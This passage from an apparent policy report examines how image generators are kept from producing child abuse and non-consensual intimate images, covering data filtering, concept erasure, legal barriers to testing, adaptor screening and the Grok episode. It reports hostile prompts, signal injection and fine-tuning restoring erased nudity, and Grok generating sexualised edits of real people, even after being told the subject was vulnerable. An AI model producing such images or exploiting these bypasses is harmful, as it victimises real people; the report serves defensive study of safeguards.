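Filtering also removes whatever appears alongside the unwanted concept. Creţu and colleagues prompted their models for images of a playground, a mother and a woman. The model trained on filtered LAION-Face was much worse at drawing playgrounds, probably because every picture in that dataset includes a face and the faces at playgrounds mostly belong to children. The model trained on filtered CC3M did not have this problem. Mothers looked about 12 years older with one dataset and 9 years older with the other. With LAION-Face, images of women and mothers were also more often paintings or other artwork and less often photographs.

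A standard measure of overall image quality detected almost none of these changes. Because it averages over many subjects, it did not change significantly in six of eight comparisons. A developer who checks only that measure could release a model that depicts motherhood oddly and not notice.

Some of the damage came from images the filter had wrongly flagged. When Creţu and colleagues used a filter with fewer false alarms, the mothers drawn by the LAION-Face model no longer looked significantly older. But the CC3M model, which had drawn playgrounds normally, now drew significantly fewer of them. Nichol and colleagues noticed that their model trained without images of people also drew an orange triangle and the recycling symbol less accurately, though they had filtered out neither. They attributed this to the smaller dataset.

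### Erasing a concept from a finished model

Training a large model from scratch is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to remove a concept from a model that has already learned it. This is called concept erasure. The usual method changes some of the weights so that the model generates something else when prompted for the unwanted concept, while other prompts work as before.

*Erased but Recoverable* (Li, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) describes three main families of methods for erasing a concept from an image generator. Guidance-based methods train the model to steer away from the concept as it turns noise into a picture. Attention-based methods weaken the part of the network that connects words in the prompt with areas of the picture. Closed-form methods calculate the new weights directly with a formula, so they need no further training.

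Researchers normally test an erased model by asking for the concept and counting how often it appears. *M-ErasureBench* (2025) gives results for three methods, first with ordinary prompts and then with prompts designed to bring the concept back. The table adds the number of queries each rate implies, assuming attempts are independent.

| | Concept appears, ordinary prompts | Query number | Concept appears, hostile prompts | Query number |
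|---|---|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 96.1% | 1 | 95.0% | 1 |
| ESD | 26.5% | 10 | 66.7% | 3 |
| UCE | 18.5% | 15 | 36.9% | 7 |
| Receler | 15.0% | 19 | 14.8% | 19 |

Receler resisted the hostile prompts better than the other two because its developers had trained it against such attacks. But the concept still appears in one picture out of seven, so it has not been erased in the ordinary sense of the word, and an attacker could expect to obtain it within 19 attempts.

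The choice of prompts can also make a method look more effective than it is. According to *Side Effects of Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2025), the usual tests check only the concept that the developer named. If the developer erased "vehicle", "car" and "red car" should be gone too, but testing only with prompts for vehicles won't show whether they are. Nudity and sexual conduct also have many sub-concepts.

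A model may still contain a concept that never appears in its test images. To look for such concepts, Shi, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *What Remains After Concept Erasure?*, compared the internal activity of models that had apparently lost a concept with that of the original model. This identified the signals that erasure had weakened. They then added those signals back while the erased model generated images, without changing its weights or the prompt.

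The results depended heavily on the concept. Nudity, which matters most for NCII, was among the easier concepts to recover. The method brought it back in 48% to 77% of test pictures across five erasure methods, while adding random signals of the same strength did so in at most 6%. Everyday objects such as bicycles and trucks also returned often. Most artistic styles and copyrighted characters did not, and Monet's style never returned.

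These figures need some caution. Shi and colleagues had two ways of choosing where to add the signals and reported whichever worked better for each case. An automatic detector counted the successes, and some of the pictures contained only textures or parts of the concept. More seriously, the signals came from the original model, so a concept that returns may have been hidden in the erased model, or the signals may have partly put it back. If a concept doesn't return, a different or stronger signal might still have worked.

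Fine-tuning can also undo erasure unintentionally. Li and colleagues find that adapting an erased model for an unrelated purpose, such as learning a new art style, can weaken or even reverse the erasure. They trace part of the problem to components of the network that change very little during fine-tuning. After fine-tuning, these components tend to drift back towards their state in the original model. Their own method leaves these components alone and makes the erasure elsewhere in the network, and it resists unrelated fine-tuning better than earlier methods. It does not aim to stop someone who fine-tunes a model specifically to restore the concept, which is harder to prevent.

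A model with a suppressed concept and a model that never learned it can look identical in a test, since neither produces the concept when asked. Hostile prompts often bring back a suppressed concept, but they cannot elicit one the model never learned unless the model can compose it from other concepts. A developer who claims that a concept is absent should therefore be able to say what was in the training data, because a clean test of the finished model cannot distinguish absence from suppression.

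### What filtering is still worth

Supporters of filtering can fairly reply that it was never meant to work alone and that a modest obstacle is better than none. People must find or make an adaptation before they can misuse an open-weight model trained on filtered data, and some will not bother. It is unclear how many will give up, because people who seek CSAM can be persistent.

A second reply is that detectors will improve, which seems likely because the ones in the experiments are old by now. A company with enough money could also have people check the pictures. Creţu and colleagues mention a rival study that reports 99% detection, though on an easier task that excluded drawings. A filter that good would still have left about 1,600 children in CC3M and 41,000 in LAION-Face. Creţu and colleagues suggest a more promising approach, finding out which pictures teach a model to draw children.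 If a child in the distant background contributes nothing, a filter can safely miss it, and developers could concentrate on the pictures that matter. None of this would help once somebody fine-tunes the model, since even a perfect filter failed in that case.

For a closed-weight service, filtering the training data may be more useful as one safeguard among several. Suppose that 50% of an attacker's attempts succeed against a model trained on unfiltered data and 22% against one trained on filtered data, and that an output filter misses 5% of prohibited pictures. Adding training-data filtering to the output filter then raises the query number from 119 to 271, so the company gets more than twice as many chances to notice the hostile prompts and close the account.

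But the layers may not be independent. The people generated by the filtered models looked about 15 on average, and an output filter is probably worse at recognising a 15-year-old as a child than a 7-year-old. If it missed 11% of these pictures instead of 5%, the benefit would almost disappear. Creţu and colleagues tested training-data filtering only on its own and call for research on how it works with other defences.

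Developers of open-weight models still need a way to make harmful fine-tuning difficult. Researchers have built models, including some image generators, that lose their abilities when fine-tuned for a forbidden task. Kale and colleagues point out two obstacles to using this approach against CSAM. First, the model would have to allow fine-tuning on images of children and on adult sexual content separately, but not on both together, and hardly anyone has studied how to do that. Second, many existing methods require the developer to train on the forbidden task itself, which the law generally prohibits in this case.

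## How can developers test for images that are illegal to make?

In the United States and most other countries, generating CSAM is a crime even when the purpose is to test an image generator. Developers therefore rely on indirect tests, which can show that a generator is probably dangerous but not how often it would produce CSAM. The UK has passed a law that would let authorised testers check this directly, but nobody can use it yet.

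### Who may do what

According to *Evaluation without Generation* (Suriyakumar, Sekhari and colleagues, 2026), trying to generate CSAM is unlawful in the United States and several other jurisdictions, whatever the tester's purpose and even if the attempt fails. Developers could therefore break the law by testing whether a model will produce it.

As Mai and colleagues explain, the US Supreme Court held in 2002 that purely synthetic images are protected speech unless they are obscene or depict an actual, identifiable child. This small gap in the law is of little use to testers, who cannot be sure of staying within it because they cannot know beforehand what a generator will produce.

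Kale and colleagues set out what different groups may do, mainly from a US and Western perspective:

| | General public | AI developers | Reporting hotlines | Police |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Use digital fingerprints of known CSAM | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Train a model on CSAM | No | Rarely | Yes | Yes |
| Generate CSAM | No | No | No | Yes |

Only the police are allowed to test directly whether a generator produces new abuse images, and Kale and colleagues point out that the police may lack the money or technical skill to do it. Hotlines cannot run this test, but they can check whether a detector recognises real abuse images.

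Developers can work with a hotline or the police, but this is slow. In *How Congress Could Stifle The Onslaught of AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material* (Mithani, 2025), David Rust-Smith, an engineer at Thorn, said that when one of Thorn's own models performs badly, Thorn's engineers have to wait for feedback from partners who are allowed to store and review CSAM. He said that Thorn would do more red-teaming if it knew which parts were legally risky.

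### What companies do instead

Grossman and colleagues at Stanford studied how companies and others were responding to AI-generated CSAM, interviewing 52 people between mid-2024 and early 2025, according to Stanford HAI's *Addressing AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*. Stanford's summary, *New Report on AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse Material*, reports that legal risk was hindering red-teaming for CSAM at mainstream AI companies. The interviewees also included teachers, police, legislators and victims, so the interviews are better evidence that legal risk hinders this testing than of how many companies are affected.

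Kale and colleagues, drawing partly on this research, write that some developers test harmless proxy concepts and others avoid such testing altogether. Outsiders can seldom tell which approach a developer takes. Mithani found that few companies discuss the subject publicly, perhaps because they fear legal consequences. Meta and Microsoft have committed to principles that include red-teaming for AI-generated CSAM. Anthropic said that its in-house experts red-team for child sexual exploitation material but did not explain how. Companies that say they "red-team for child safety" could therefore be doing very different amounts of testing.

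Tech Coalition's industry guide *How red teaming can help reduce child safety risks in generative AI* advises red teams to imitate offenders realistically while staying within the law. A team can do both for most kinds of misuse, but the two conflict for CSAM because the offender's aim is to obtain an image that is illegal to make.

Developers can still test some safeguards separately. They can send hostile requests to a prompt filter while the image model is disconnected, so no picture can result. A hotline can run an image filter on material it already holds, much as the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children helped evaluate OpenAI's classifier. These tests measure how well the filters work but not what the model would draw if the filters failed, which is the more important question for an open-weight model.

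### The UK's testing defence

The UK government's *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025) acknowledged that companies were legally blocked from testing whether an AI system can produce CSAM, NCII or extreme pornography, or faced significant legal risk if they tried. Section 111 of the Crime and Policing Act 2026 is meant to fix this with a "technology testing defence". It lets a government minister, the Secretary of State, make regulations that protect authorised testers from prosecution, but it does not itself make any test lawful.

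The Act does not limit authorisation to particular kinds of organisation, so the Secretary of State could authorise a developer, a charity or an academic laboratory. The memorandum also mentions officials in the Home Office or another department. The testing must aim to find out whether a technology was made or adapted to create prohibited material, or whether people could use it to do so. The defence could therefore cover testing a suspicious adaptor or an ordinary general-purpose generator.

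The law defines "prohibited material" by a list of offences. The list for England and Wales covers indecent photographs of children, other prohibited images of children, extreme pornography, and intimate images of adults made or shared without consent. It also includes the new offence of possessing an image generator made for child sexual abuse, because testers may need to hold such a generator to examine it. The lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland differ somewhat, and ministers can amend all three by regulation.

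The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation and make it an offence, punishable by a fine, to break them. They may also allow the Secretary of State to suspend or withdraw an authorisation, and may charge testers fees. In Parallel Parliament's *Crime and Policing Bill Debate* (2025), the minister promised "rigorous oversight and strict mandatory operational safeguards". Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations but not each authorisation. The memorandum treats authorisations as an administrative matter so that the list of testers can change quickly.

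Section 111 came into force on 29 June 2026, but that only allowed ministers to start making regulations. In November 2026, Mai and colleagues described the defence as not yet operational. For now, British developers have no more protection than before. According to the UK government's factsheet *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), the media regulator Ofcom and the intelligence agencies do have defences to the new image-generator offence.

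Even a lawful test would cause harm, because each success creates another abuse image. Mai and colleagues consider generating such an image a form of revictimisation in itself, and Kale and colleagues warn that exposure to CSAM can cause trauma and post-traumatic stress disorder. If a generator produced CSAM in 1% of attempts, a test of 3,000 attempts would create about 30 abuse images. Testers who only want to know whether the capability exists could stop after the first image. Measuring the rate precisely would require creating many more, which is hard to justify for every new model.

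### Exemptions elsewhere

The United States has no comparable defence. Mai and colleagues found no exemption or statutory mechanism for authorised testing. Mithani reports that some states, such as Arkansas, have exempted adversarial testing from their laws against possessing CSAM, but a state exemption does not protect testers from federal prosecution.

Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford who worked on the interview study, told Mithani that testers are working "with one hand tied behind their backs". Pfefferkorn recommends a short, narrowly drafted federal law. The Justice Department could also issue a public letter promising not to prosecute, as it did in 2022 for good-faith research on computer security. A letter would be quicker, but a later administration could withdraw it. The same is true of an executive order. Companies could negotiate private agreements with the department,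 but that would be impractical for more than a few companies.

The main objection to an exemption is that offenders might pose as testers. Pfefferkorn suggests protecting only a company's employees and contractors. This would probably keep out most impostors, but it would also exclude independent researchers, who have found many of the known weaknesses in image generators. An exemption also faces a political obstacle because some people in Washington see it as a favour to large technology companies, which they think deserve punishment instead.

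An exemption would not make anyone run the tests. The Pixel Envy post *Adequate Red Teaming of A.I. Models Requires Better Policy* agrees with Pfefferkorn that the law should change, but doubts that xAI, the maker of Grok, is much interested in making its model safer.

The EU's 2011 directive on child sexual abuse left more room for national exemptions. It covered only acts committed "without right" and let member states provide a defence for material with a purpose such as medicine or science. Whether such a defence would protect a company's red team depends on national law. A developer that works in several countries also needs permission in each of them, because a British authorisation would not prevent a prosecution in the United States.

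### Testing the components

Thorn suggests a way to assess a model without asking it for anything illegal. Testers check separately whether the model can draw a child and whether it can draw a nude adult, which are both generally lawful tests. If it can do both, Thorn's rule is to presume that it can produce sexual images of children. The rule relies on concept composition, a model's ability to combine concepts it learned separately.

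The rule is cautious and would flag a large share of general-purpose models. Nearly all of them can draw a child, so the result depends on whether a model can also draw a nude adult. The open-weight models that Giakoumoglou and colleagues tested produced sexual content for almost half of the sexual prompts, so most of them would presumably be flagged.

A component test doesn't show how often a model combines the two components, or whether it ever does. In Kale and colleagues' experiment with blonde hair and eyeglasses, an attacker would have needed about 3,000 attempts to be 95% sure of obtaining the combination from one model, and about 200 from another. A component test would have flagged both models. At ten seconds a picture, the first attack would take a little over eight hours and the second about half an hour. If the weights are public, neither delay offers much protection, so it seems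 reasonable to presume that both models are capable. The difference matters more for a closed-weight service, whose operator has a chance to notice 3,000 suspicious requests.

A model that passes a component test is not necessarily safe. Testers may have failed to find the prompts that produce nudity, and fine-tuning can add a missing component. If a generator edits uploaded photographs, the user can supply the child's likeness, so the model doesn't need to be able to draw one. Mai and colleagues also describe cases in which no single tool can produce the prohibited content but several used together can, which a test of one file would miss.

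Testers also have to apply the rule to the model without its filters, because a service that blocks all nudity would pass even if the underlying model could draw both components.

### Testing a harmless proxy

Testers can use a proxy concept to measure how often a model combines two things, which a component test can't do. They choose a harmless combination that should be about as hard for the model as the prohibited one and count the successes. Creţu and colleagues used images of children wearing glasses as their proxy. It is hard to know whether the results carry over to CSAM.

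A good proxy would rank models in the same order as the forbidden test, and ideally the two success rates would have a known relationship. Glasses might fail as a proxy for nudity because a model may have learned one much better than the other. Glasses are common in ordinary photographs, whereas a developer may have removed most nudity from the training data. Glasses also cover a small part of the face, while nudity changes how the whole figure looks. Mai and colleagues add that a model may represent the prohibited content differently from the proxy in its weights, and that offenders may customise models in ways that proxy tests do not simulate.

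Safeguards can also reduce prohibited output without affecting the proxy. A developer may have trained a model to refuse sexual requests, or tried to erase nudity from it, but neither measure would stop it from drawing glasses. The proxy would then make the model look more dangerous than it is in ordinary use, though it could be closer to the truth for an attacker who knows how to undo the safeguards. A proxy result is therefore mainly evidence of a model's ability to combine concepts, and only limited evidence of how well its safeguards work.

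To check a proxy properly, researchers would have to compare a number of models' success rates on the proxy with their success rates on the prohibited content. They can't lawfully measure the latter, so they can't establish how good the proxy is. They can compare harmless proxies with one another, for example by testing whether models that are good at adding glasses are also good at adding hats. If the proxies disagree, there is little reason to trust any of them. Even if they agree, researchers would still be assuming that the prohibited combination follows the same pattern.

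Mai and colleagues suggest that organisations authorised under section 111 could repeat proxy tests on real prohibited content. This may be the most valuable use of the defence, because a few direct tests could show everyone else how far to trust proxy tests. It might also require few abuse images. If authorised testers took 20 models and stopped testing each one after its first prohibited image, they would create at most 20 images. The number of attempts needed would give only a rough estimate of how often each model produces prohibited images, but 20 such estimates could show whether the proxy ranked the models sensibly.

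Proxies work much better for intimate images of adults. Testers can use photographs of consenting volunteers. A photograph doesn't show whether its subject consented, so a generator that will undress a volunteer would presumably also undress someone who had not agreed. Mai and colleagues cite an audit of 155 face-swap services, 70% of which put faces onto nude images when asked. Volunteers are a weaker proxy for celebrities, whose faces a model may have learned from its training data. A test with volunteers would also miss a filter that recognises famous people and blocks intimate images of them.

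### Examining a model without making pictures

Suriyakumar and colleagues, from MIT, Boston University and Thorn, wanted to find out what an adaptor had been made for without generating anything, an approach called non-generative assessment. They had in mind adaptor-sharing websites, which can't examine every upload by generating pictures. Users of one such site train hundreds of thousands of adaptors a month.

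Their method, Gaussian probing, works as follows:

1. Add the adaptor to the model it was made for.
2. Give the adapted model random noise, without a prompt, and let it carry out its usual denoising steps.
3. Record the activity in chosen layers of the network at each step, but never convert the result into a picture.
4. Repeat this with fresh noise and average the recordings into one list of numbers.
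5. Give the list to a classifier that has learned from adaptors whose purpose is known.

If Hₜ(νⱼ) is the activity at step t when the model starts from noise νⱼ, the average over m samples of noise and T steps is:

Φ = (1/mT) Σⱼ Σₜ Hₜ(νⱼ)

Activity in a single run depends heavily on the starting noise. Averaging removes most of this variation and leaves the adaptor's typical effect. Adaptors change a model in a fairly restricted way, so their effects should vary in a limited number of directions. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore expected that a simple classifier, which weights the numbers and adds them up, might be enough. A simple classifier can learn from few examples, which is useful because researchers have access to very few adaptors made for CSAM.

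The researchers rejected some other methods on legal grounds. One earlier method needs a small set of images of the concept being tested, which would be unlawful to use here. Another adjusts the noise to separate the two kinds of adaptor as well as possible. They avoided it because the adjusted noise might lead the model towards CSAM, and a court might treat that as intent to generate such material.

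The legal position may not be completely clear even for ordinary noise. Mai and colleagues note that US guidance counts data that can be converted into an image as CSAM, and a diffusion model that finishes its denoising steps holds such data, at least briefly. The same concern doesn't apply to the averaged activity, which blends many runs and isn't an image in another format. In the UK, possessing an adaptor optimised for CSAM is now an offence in itself, so a laboratory would need legal cover to keep one for testing, whatever method it used. Suriyakumar and colleagues never held such adaptors, because authorised organisations kept them throughout.

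### What the classifier learned

The team first tested the method on lawful material. They trained 1,000 adaptors on ordinary pictures and 1,000 on adult pornography, varying the training settings at random so that the settings would not reveal which kind of image an adaptor was trained on. They used three open-weight image models with between 860 million and 12 billion weights. As a baseline, they trained a second classifier on a compressed version of the adaptors' weights.

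A classifier might do well in such a test only because it recognises which collection of pictures an adaptor was trained on, without having learned anything about pornography. The team therefore left whole collections out of the classifiers' training and tested the classifiers on adaptors made from those collections. The simpler baseline did better than Gaussian probing on two of the three models.

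A further test showed why. On those two models, the baseline could also tell apart adaptors trained on two collections of harmless pictures, so it was picking up peculiarities of each collection. Gaussian probing performed close to chance when both collections were harmless or both were pornographic, but it distinguished well between a harmless collection and a pornographic one. On the third model, it seemed to use both the peculiarities of each collection and whether the pictures were pornographic.

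The baseline's weakness became more obvious with over 1,000 adaptors uploaded to a public site. Those made for adult content tended to change the model's weights more, and the baseline relied on this difference. Given a random adult adaptor and a random harmless one, it scored the adult one higher 92% of the time. After the team removed the difference without changing what the adaptors did, the baseline's figure fell to 83%, while Gaussian probing's rose from 92% to 94%. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of disguise, and Suriyakumar and colleagues say others need study.

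### A perfect score on 126 adaptors

The authorised organisations had 126 adaptors specialised for CSAM, spread unevenly over the three models. For comparison, the team collected about 1,000 ordinary and adult adaptors from a public site. They split the collection in five different ways, each time training the classifier on one part and testing it on the rest. Gaussian probing detected every CSAM adaptor in these tests.

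| | Smallest model | Middle model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| CSAM adaptors tested | 18 | 34 | 74 |
| CSAM adaptors caught | 18 | 34 | 74 |
| Miss rate the result cannot rule out | 15% | 8% | 4% |
| Ordinary adaptors wrongly flagged | Under 1% | Under 1% | 4.2% |
| Samples of noise per adaptor | 512 | 512 | 4 |

*The miss rates are upper 95% limits, calculated from the number of adaptors tested.*

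These limits assume that the adaptors are independent and resemble those that the classifier would meet in use. If a few people made most of them, the evidence is weaker than it appears, because the classifier may have learned those people's habits. Suriyakumar and colleagues withheld where the adaptors came from and how they were verified, so that offenders could not use the paper to find them. This is a good reason, but outsiders cannot judge how varied the adaptors were without that information. The researchers describe the result as evidence that the groups can be separated under current conditions, not as a claim of near-perfect detection in practice.

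Gaussian probing outperformed the baseline more clearly with CSAM than with adult content. It separated CSAM adaptors from both other groups on all three models. The baseline scored a CSAM adaptor above another kind only 68% to 87% of the time, probably because it had to learn from a very long list of numbers and very few examples.

The false alarms are harder to interpret. The classifier flagged roughly 2% to 4% of the adult adaptors, but some of those may have been trained on CSAM. The ordinary adaptors it flagged were most likely mistakes. The higher figure for the largest model may be due to using just four samples of noise, which the team attributed to computing and security constraints.

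On a large site, even a small false-alarm rate could make most flags wrong. Suppose that people upload 100,000 adaptors for the largest model, of which 100 are specialised for CSAM. If the classifier performed as it did in the study, it would catch all 100 but also flag about 4,200 ordinary adaptors, so only one flag in 43 would be correct. With a false-alarm rate of 1%, one in 11 would be correct. The site's staff could not lawfully settle doubtful cases by generating pictures. They could block everything flagged, which would be unfair to many uploaders, or pass the doubtful cases to an authorised tester if there were one.

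More samples of noise might reduce the errors, but they would also take longer. If each run took five seconds, 512 runs would take about 43 minutes per adaptor, or roughly 71,000 machine-hours for 100,000 uploads. Four runs would take 20 seconds per adaptor. A site could run the four-run test on every upload and the 512-run test only on those the first test flags, but this would help only if the four-run test rarely missed a CSAM adaptor.

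### Specialised models and capable models

Gaussian probing detects specialisation, which means training an adaptor directly on a particular kind of content. Suriyakumar and colleagues state that it does not cover every way a harmful capability can arise. Two adaptors that each look harmless may produce prohibited content when used together, and merging several models can have a similar effect.

The method also detects a category of content rather than a particular person. Mai and colleagues regard this as a serious gap for NCII, where an adaptor may be harmful because it combines nudity with one woman's likeness. Identifying such an adaptor without generating more images of her remains an open problem. Some evidence suggests that a model's internal activity contains information about identity, but it is unclear whether this is reliable enough for a site to act on.

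So far, the method offers little help to a developer about to release a general-purpose model. Such a model may be able to produce CSAM through concept composition, without being trained to. Unlike an adaptor, it has no earlier version that lacks the capability and could serve as a comparison. A classifier would need examples of general-purpose models that can produce CSAM and of others that cannot, but without a testing exemption, developers cannot lawfully test directly which models are which.

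## Does a test before release stay valid after release?

A test result applies to one version of one system, used roughly as the testers used it. A company can change its closed-weight service at any time, and anyone who downloads an open-weight model can modify it. An old result may still be a reasonable guide after a small change, but changes that look small can have large effects.

### What makes a result out of date

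New features are the most obvious reason a test can stop being valid after release. For example, a test of a generator that accepts only text doesn't cover a later feature that lets users upload photographs. Mai and colleagues cite research in which an editing function brought back nudity that developers seemed to have removed from a model.

A company may also loosen a filter, perhaps because customers complain that it blocks harmless requests. In the experiment by Kharlapenko and colleagues, one attack succeeded about one time in eight when the filter was lenient and never when it was strict.

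Business customers may run the same model with different safeguards. In OpenAI's test of ChatGPT Images 2.0, the two filters together missed 27 prohibited pictures out of 3,112 attempts, but the image filter alone missed 87. If a customer's product used only the image filter, 2.8% of the same attempts would end in a violation instead of 0.9%.

Updates to a model can accidentally undo a safeguard. Li and colleagues found that unrelated fine-tuning can bring back an erased concept, so an update meant to improve how the model draws animals, for example, could also restore its ability to produce prohibited content.

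Even if the system stays the same, somebody may find a new attack. Axios' *Grok jailbreak creates sexual, violent images* (2026) reports that a way around ChatGPT's image safeguards also worked on Grok, though not on every attempt. A company therefore has reason to repeat its tests both when it changes its own generator and when somebody gets around a rival's safeguards.

The people users target can also change. Mai and colleagues cite a study of one online forum in which 55.8% of the targets of AI-made nude images were not celebrities, up from 4.7% in earlier research. A test that used only famous faces would have become much less relevant.

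### Image editing on Grok

In late December 2025, xAI gave users of its social network X a one-click way to have its chatbot Grok edit pictures posted there. Many users asked Grok to put women, and some children, in bikinis or sexual poses, and Grok posted the results publicly. Interest grew sharply on 31 December, when Elon Musk shared a Grok-generated picture of himself in a bikini.

The New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* (Conger, Freedman and Thompson, 2026) used data from a company that collects posts on X. Grok posted more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. The reporters ran 525,000 of the images through two AI models, one to detect women and one to detect sexual content, and checked a selection by hand. They estimated that at least 41% of the posts, or 1.8 million, contained sexualised images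 of women.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate based its estimate of 3 million on a random sample of 20,000 images from 11 days. An AI tool classed 65% of them as photorealistic sexualised images of people. The researchers also found 101 sexualised images that appeared to show children, which implies about 23,000 in total. With sampling error alone, the true number could be between roughly 19,000 and 28,000.

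The second estimate is higher partly because it includes men and children and counts any realistic picture of a person in swimwear or underwear. Neither estimate is a count of NCII. The Center for Countering Digital Hate did not see the prompts or the original pictures, so it could not tell whether the people shown had consented or whether the originals were already sexualised. If one in ten of the newspaper's 1.8 million images was made without consent, that would still be 180,000 in nine days.

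### What xAI changed, and what retesting found

X limited the feature to paying users on 8 or 9 January 2026 (sources differ), which greatly reduced the number of images. On 14 January, it announced that it had stopped the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing. The restriction also applied to paying users, according to Bloomberg Law's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026).

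However, Conger and colleagues report that the fix did not extend to Grok's app or website. PBS's *Musk’s Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images* also reports that the separate Grok Imagine app could still generate explicit images.

Nine reporters then tested Grok for Reuters' *Exclusive-Despite new curbs, Elon Musk’s Grok at times produces sexualized images* (2026). The Independent's *Grok generates sexualised images even when told subjects don’t consent* reports that they uploaded clothed photographs of themselves and one another and asked for sexually provocative or humiliating versions. In mid-January, Grok complied with 45 of 55 requests. In 31 of those 45 cases, the reporters had warned it that the person was particularly vulnerable. In late January, it complied with a smaller share, 29 of 43 requests, but a gap that large would arise by chance about one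 time in ten.

ChatGPT, Gemini and Llama refused the same or nearly the same requests. Grok's public account on X was producing fewer sexualised images than before, so xAI's changes had some effect where outsiders could easily see the results.

Others found similar gaps. Engadget's *Grok, which maybe stopped undressing women without their consent, still undresses men* reports that a reporter for The Verge got Grok to undress him in photographs in the app, on the website and through the chatbot on X. The website did not require an account. IBTimes UK's *Grok Continues Hosting Sexualised Deepfakes of Famous Women Months After xAI Pledge* reports that sexualised deepfakes of famous women remained on Grok's website months after the pledge and disappeared shortly after reporters asked about them.

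The best evidence on whether the problem lasted comes from Fontana, Rahimzadeh and Zannettou (2026), in *@Grok Put Her in a Bunny Suit*. Between 19 February and 27 March, they collected a roughly random sample of public conversations with Grok on X and examined about 50,000 in which it had made an image. An AI model flagged 2,643 in which a user seemed to have asked for and received a sexualised image of a real person. A human reviewer confirmed 1,526, about 3% of the 50,000. In 57 of these, the users presented themselves as the person in the picture, so they may have consented.

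Confirmed cases appeared throughout the five weeks. The drop from 65% to 3% doesn't measure the effect of xAI's changes, because the first figure covers all sexualised images and the second covers only explicit requests that Grok fulfilled. The 3% also excludes 1,436 conversations whose images were no longer available, perhaps because X had removed some of them.

Many of the requests were for edits that might have looked harmless on their own. Fontana and colleagues conclude that safeguards need to consider the whole conversation, including the pictures. Testers would also need to test whole conversations, because a filter could pass every test on single requests and still miss the combined effect of several.

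### The tests that would have exposed the problem

Almost any test of the new feature with photographs of real people would have exposed the problem. Reuters needed only nine willing colleagues and a few dozen requests. If Grok complies with 45 of 55 requests, two requests have a 97% chance of producing at least one sexualised image, and Grok presumably complied at least as often before the January changes. The reporters did not ask for full nudity or sex acts, so a test like theirs raises far fewer legal problems than testing for CSAM.

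A slightly larger test would have included men as well as women and every place where people could use Grok. xAI could also have offered the feature to a small group first and looked at what they made. If 65% of the pictures were sexualised, a reviewer looking at ten at random would almost certainly have seen the problem. Early users might have behaved better than those who arrived after Musk's post, so this trial is less reliable than testers making the requests themselves.

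Seck and Maier (2026), in *EU Moves to Regulate AI Nudification, But Key Challenges Remain*, argue that a company should assess the risks of such a feature before launching it, and that an outpouring of images on this scale suggests X did not do so in good faith. But a test helps only if the company is willing to act on the result. xAI may not have regarded many of these images as failures, since Grok's terms of service warn that some output may involve sexual situations and Musk publicised the feature with a bikini picture.

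We can therefore learn little from the Grok episode about the limits of testing before release. Testing can miss rare failures, but Grok's was so common that a tester would probably have found it in the first few attempts. A generator could pass every test described so far in this section and still produce prohibited images for a skilled attacker.

### How much monitoring can make up for

Companies that run closed-weight services can reply that they don't need to find every failure in advance, because they can monitor what the service produces and correct it quickly. This is a good argument, especially for rare failures. If one image in a million is prohibited, a test of 3,000 images will almost certainly include none, but a service that makes ten million images a day will produce about ten on its first day. If the company notices one of them, it can block similar requests for all users at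 once.

Monitoring also lets a company close accounts. The 1,526 cases that Fontana and colleagues confirmed came from 839 users, and the nine most active users accounted for a fifth of the cases. If X had closed each account after its first case, it would have prevented the other 687 cases, or 45%, assuming nobody opened a new account. The true share might be higher, because the researchers saw only a sample of each user's requests.

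The other 55% would still have happened, since monitoring can catch a first offence only after someone has made the request. Monitoring can still block the finished picture, but only if it detects the problem before the user receives the picture. The Center for Countering Digital Hate estimates that Grok produced an average of 190 sexualised images a minute. At that rate, a one-hour delay allows about 11,000 more images, and a one-day delay about 274,000. X took more than a week to restrict the feature.

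People also have to check the conversations that monitoring flags. In the study by Fontana and colleagues, about 42% of the conversations that the AI model flagged were not confirmed cases. A company may reasonably accept a few failures involving graphic violence and learn from them, but a failure involving CSAM or NCII may already have harmed someone by the time the company learns of it, so monitoring is a much poorer substitute for testing in those cases.

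### After an open-weight model is downloaded

The developer of an open-weight model cannot correct its mistakes in this way, because it can't see what users make and they can leave out its filters. If it releases a safer version, people can keep using the old one. Mai and colleagues point out that a developer can ask people to give contact details and accept rules before downloading a model, but this only records who downloaded the model and cannot enforce the rules. Watermarks may help investigators trace a picture to a model, but research is mixed on whether they survive fine-tuning.

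The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) states in *Our approach to tackling AI-generated child sexual abuse material* that "pre‑deployment checks on base models alone cannot fully prevent misuse", even with stronger legal powers to test. A base model is the general-purpose model that people adapt. AISI also wants safeguards where people share and use models, and has published guidance with Thorn for websites that host models.

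The number of adaptors in circulation shows why checking the base model is not enough. In *Deepfakes on Demand*, Hawkins, Russell and Mittelstadt (2025) searched a popular sharing site for models that their makers had tagged as depicting a celebrity. They found 34,439, of which 80% were adaptors. People had downloaded these models almost 15 million times since November 2022. The researchers also looked more closely at about 2,000 models for making images of identifiable people and found that 96% depicted women. Some of the people tagged as celebrities were hardly public figures, including one with fewer than 10,000 Instagram followers.

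The figure of about 35,000 is not a count of NCII generators, because Hawkins and colleagues did not generate any pictures and many of the models may have had other uses. Uploaders had tagged 14.5% of the models "sexy" and less than 1% "nude" or "nsfw", but they had a reason to avoid the more explicit tags because the site banned sexual depictions of real people. The count also omits models that people share privately.

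A non-sexual adaptor can still contribute to NCII. It may have been trained only to reproduce a particular woman's appearance, while the base model can generate nudity but not her likeness. Together they may be able to produce an intimate image of her. The base model's developer could truthfully report that the model had failed to depict her before release, and a site hosting the adaptor could truthfully report that the adaptor's training pictures contained no nudity.

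Testers cannot try all the combinations in advance. If 35,000 adaptors were all compatible, they would form about 600 million pairs. Making one picture from each pair, at ten seconds each, would take 1.7 million machine-hours, and every new adaptor would add another 35,000 pairs. People uploaded almost 2,400 new celebrity models to the site in December 2024. Screening adaptors without generating pictures would be faster, but it cannot yet identify the person an adaptor depicts.

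### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

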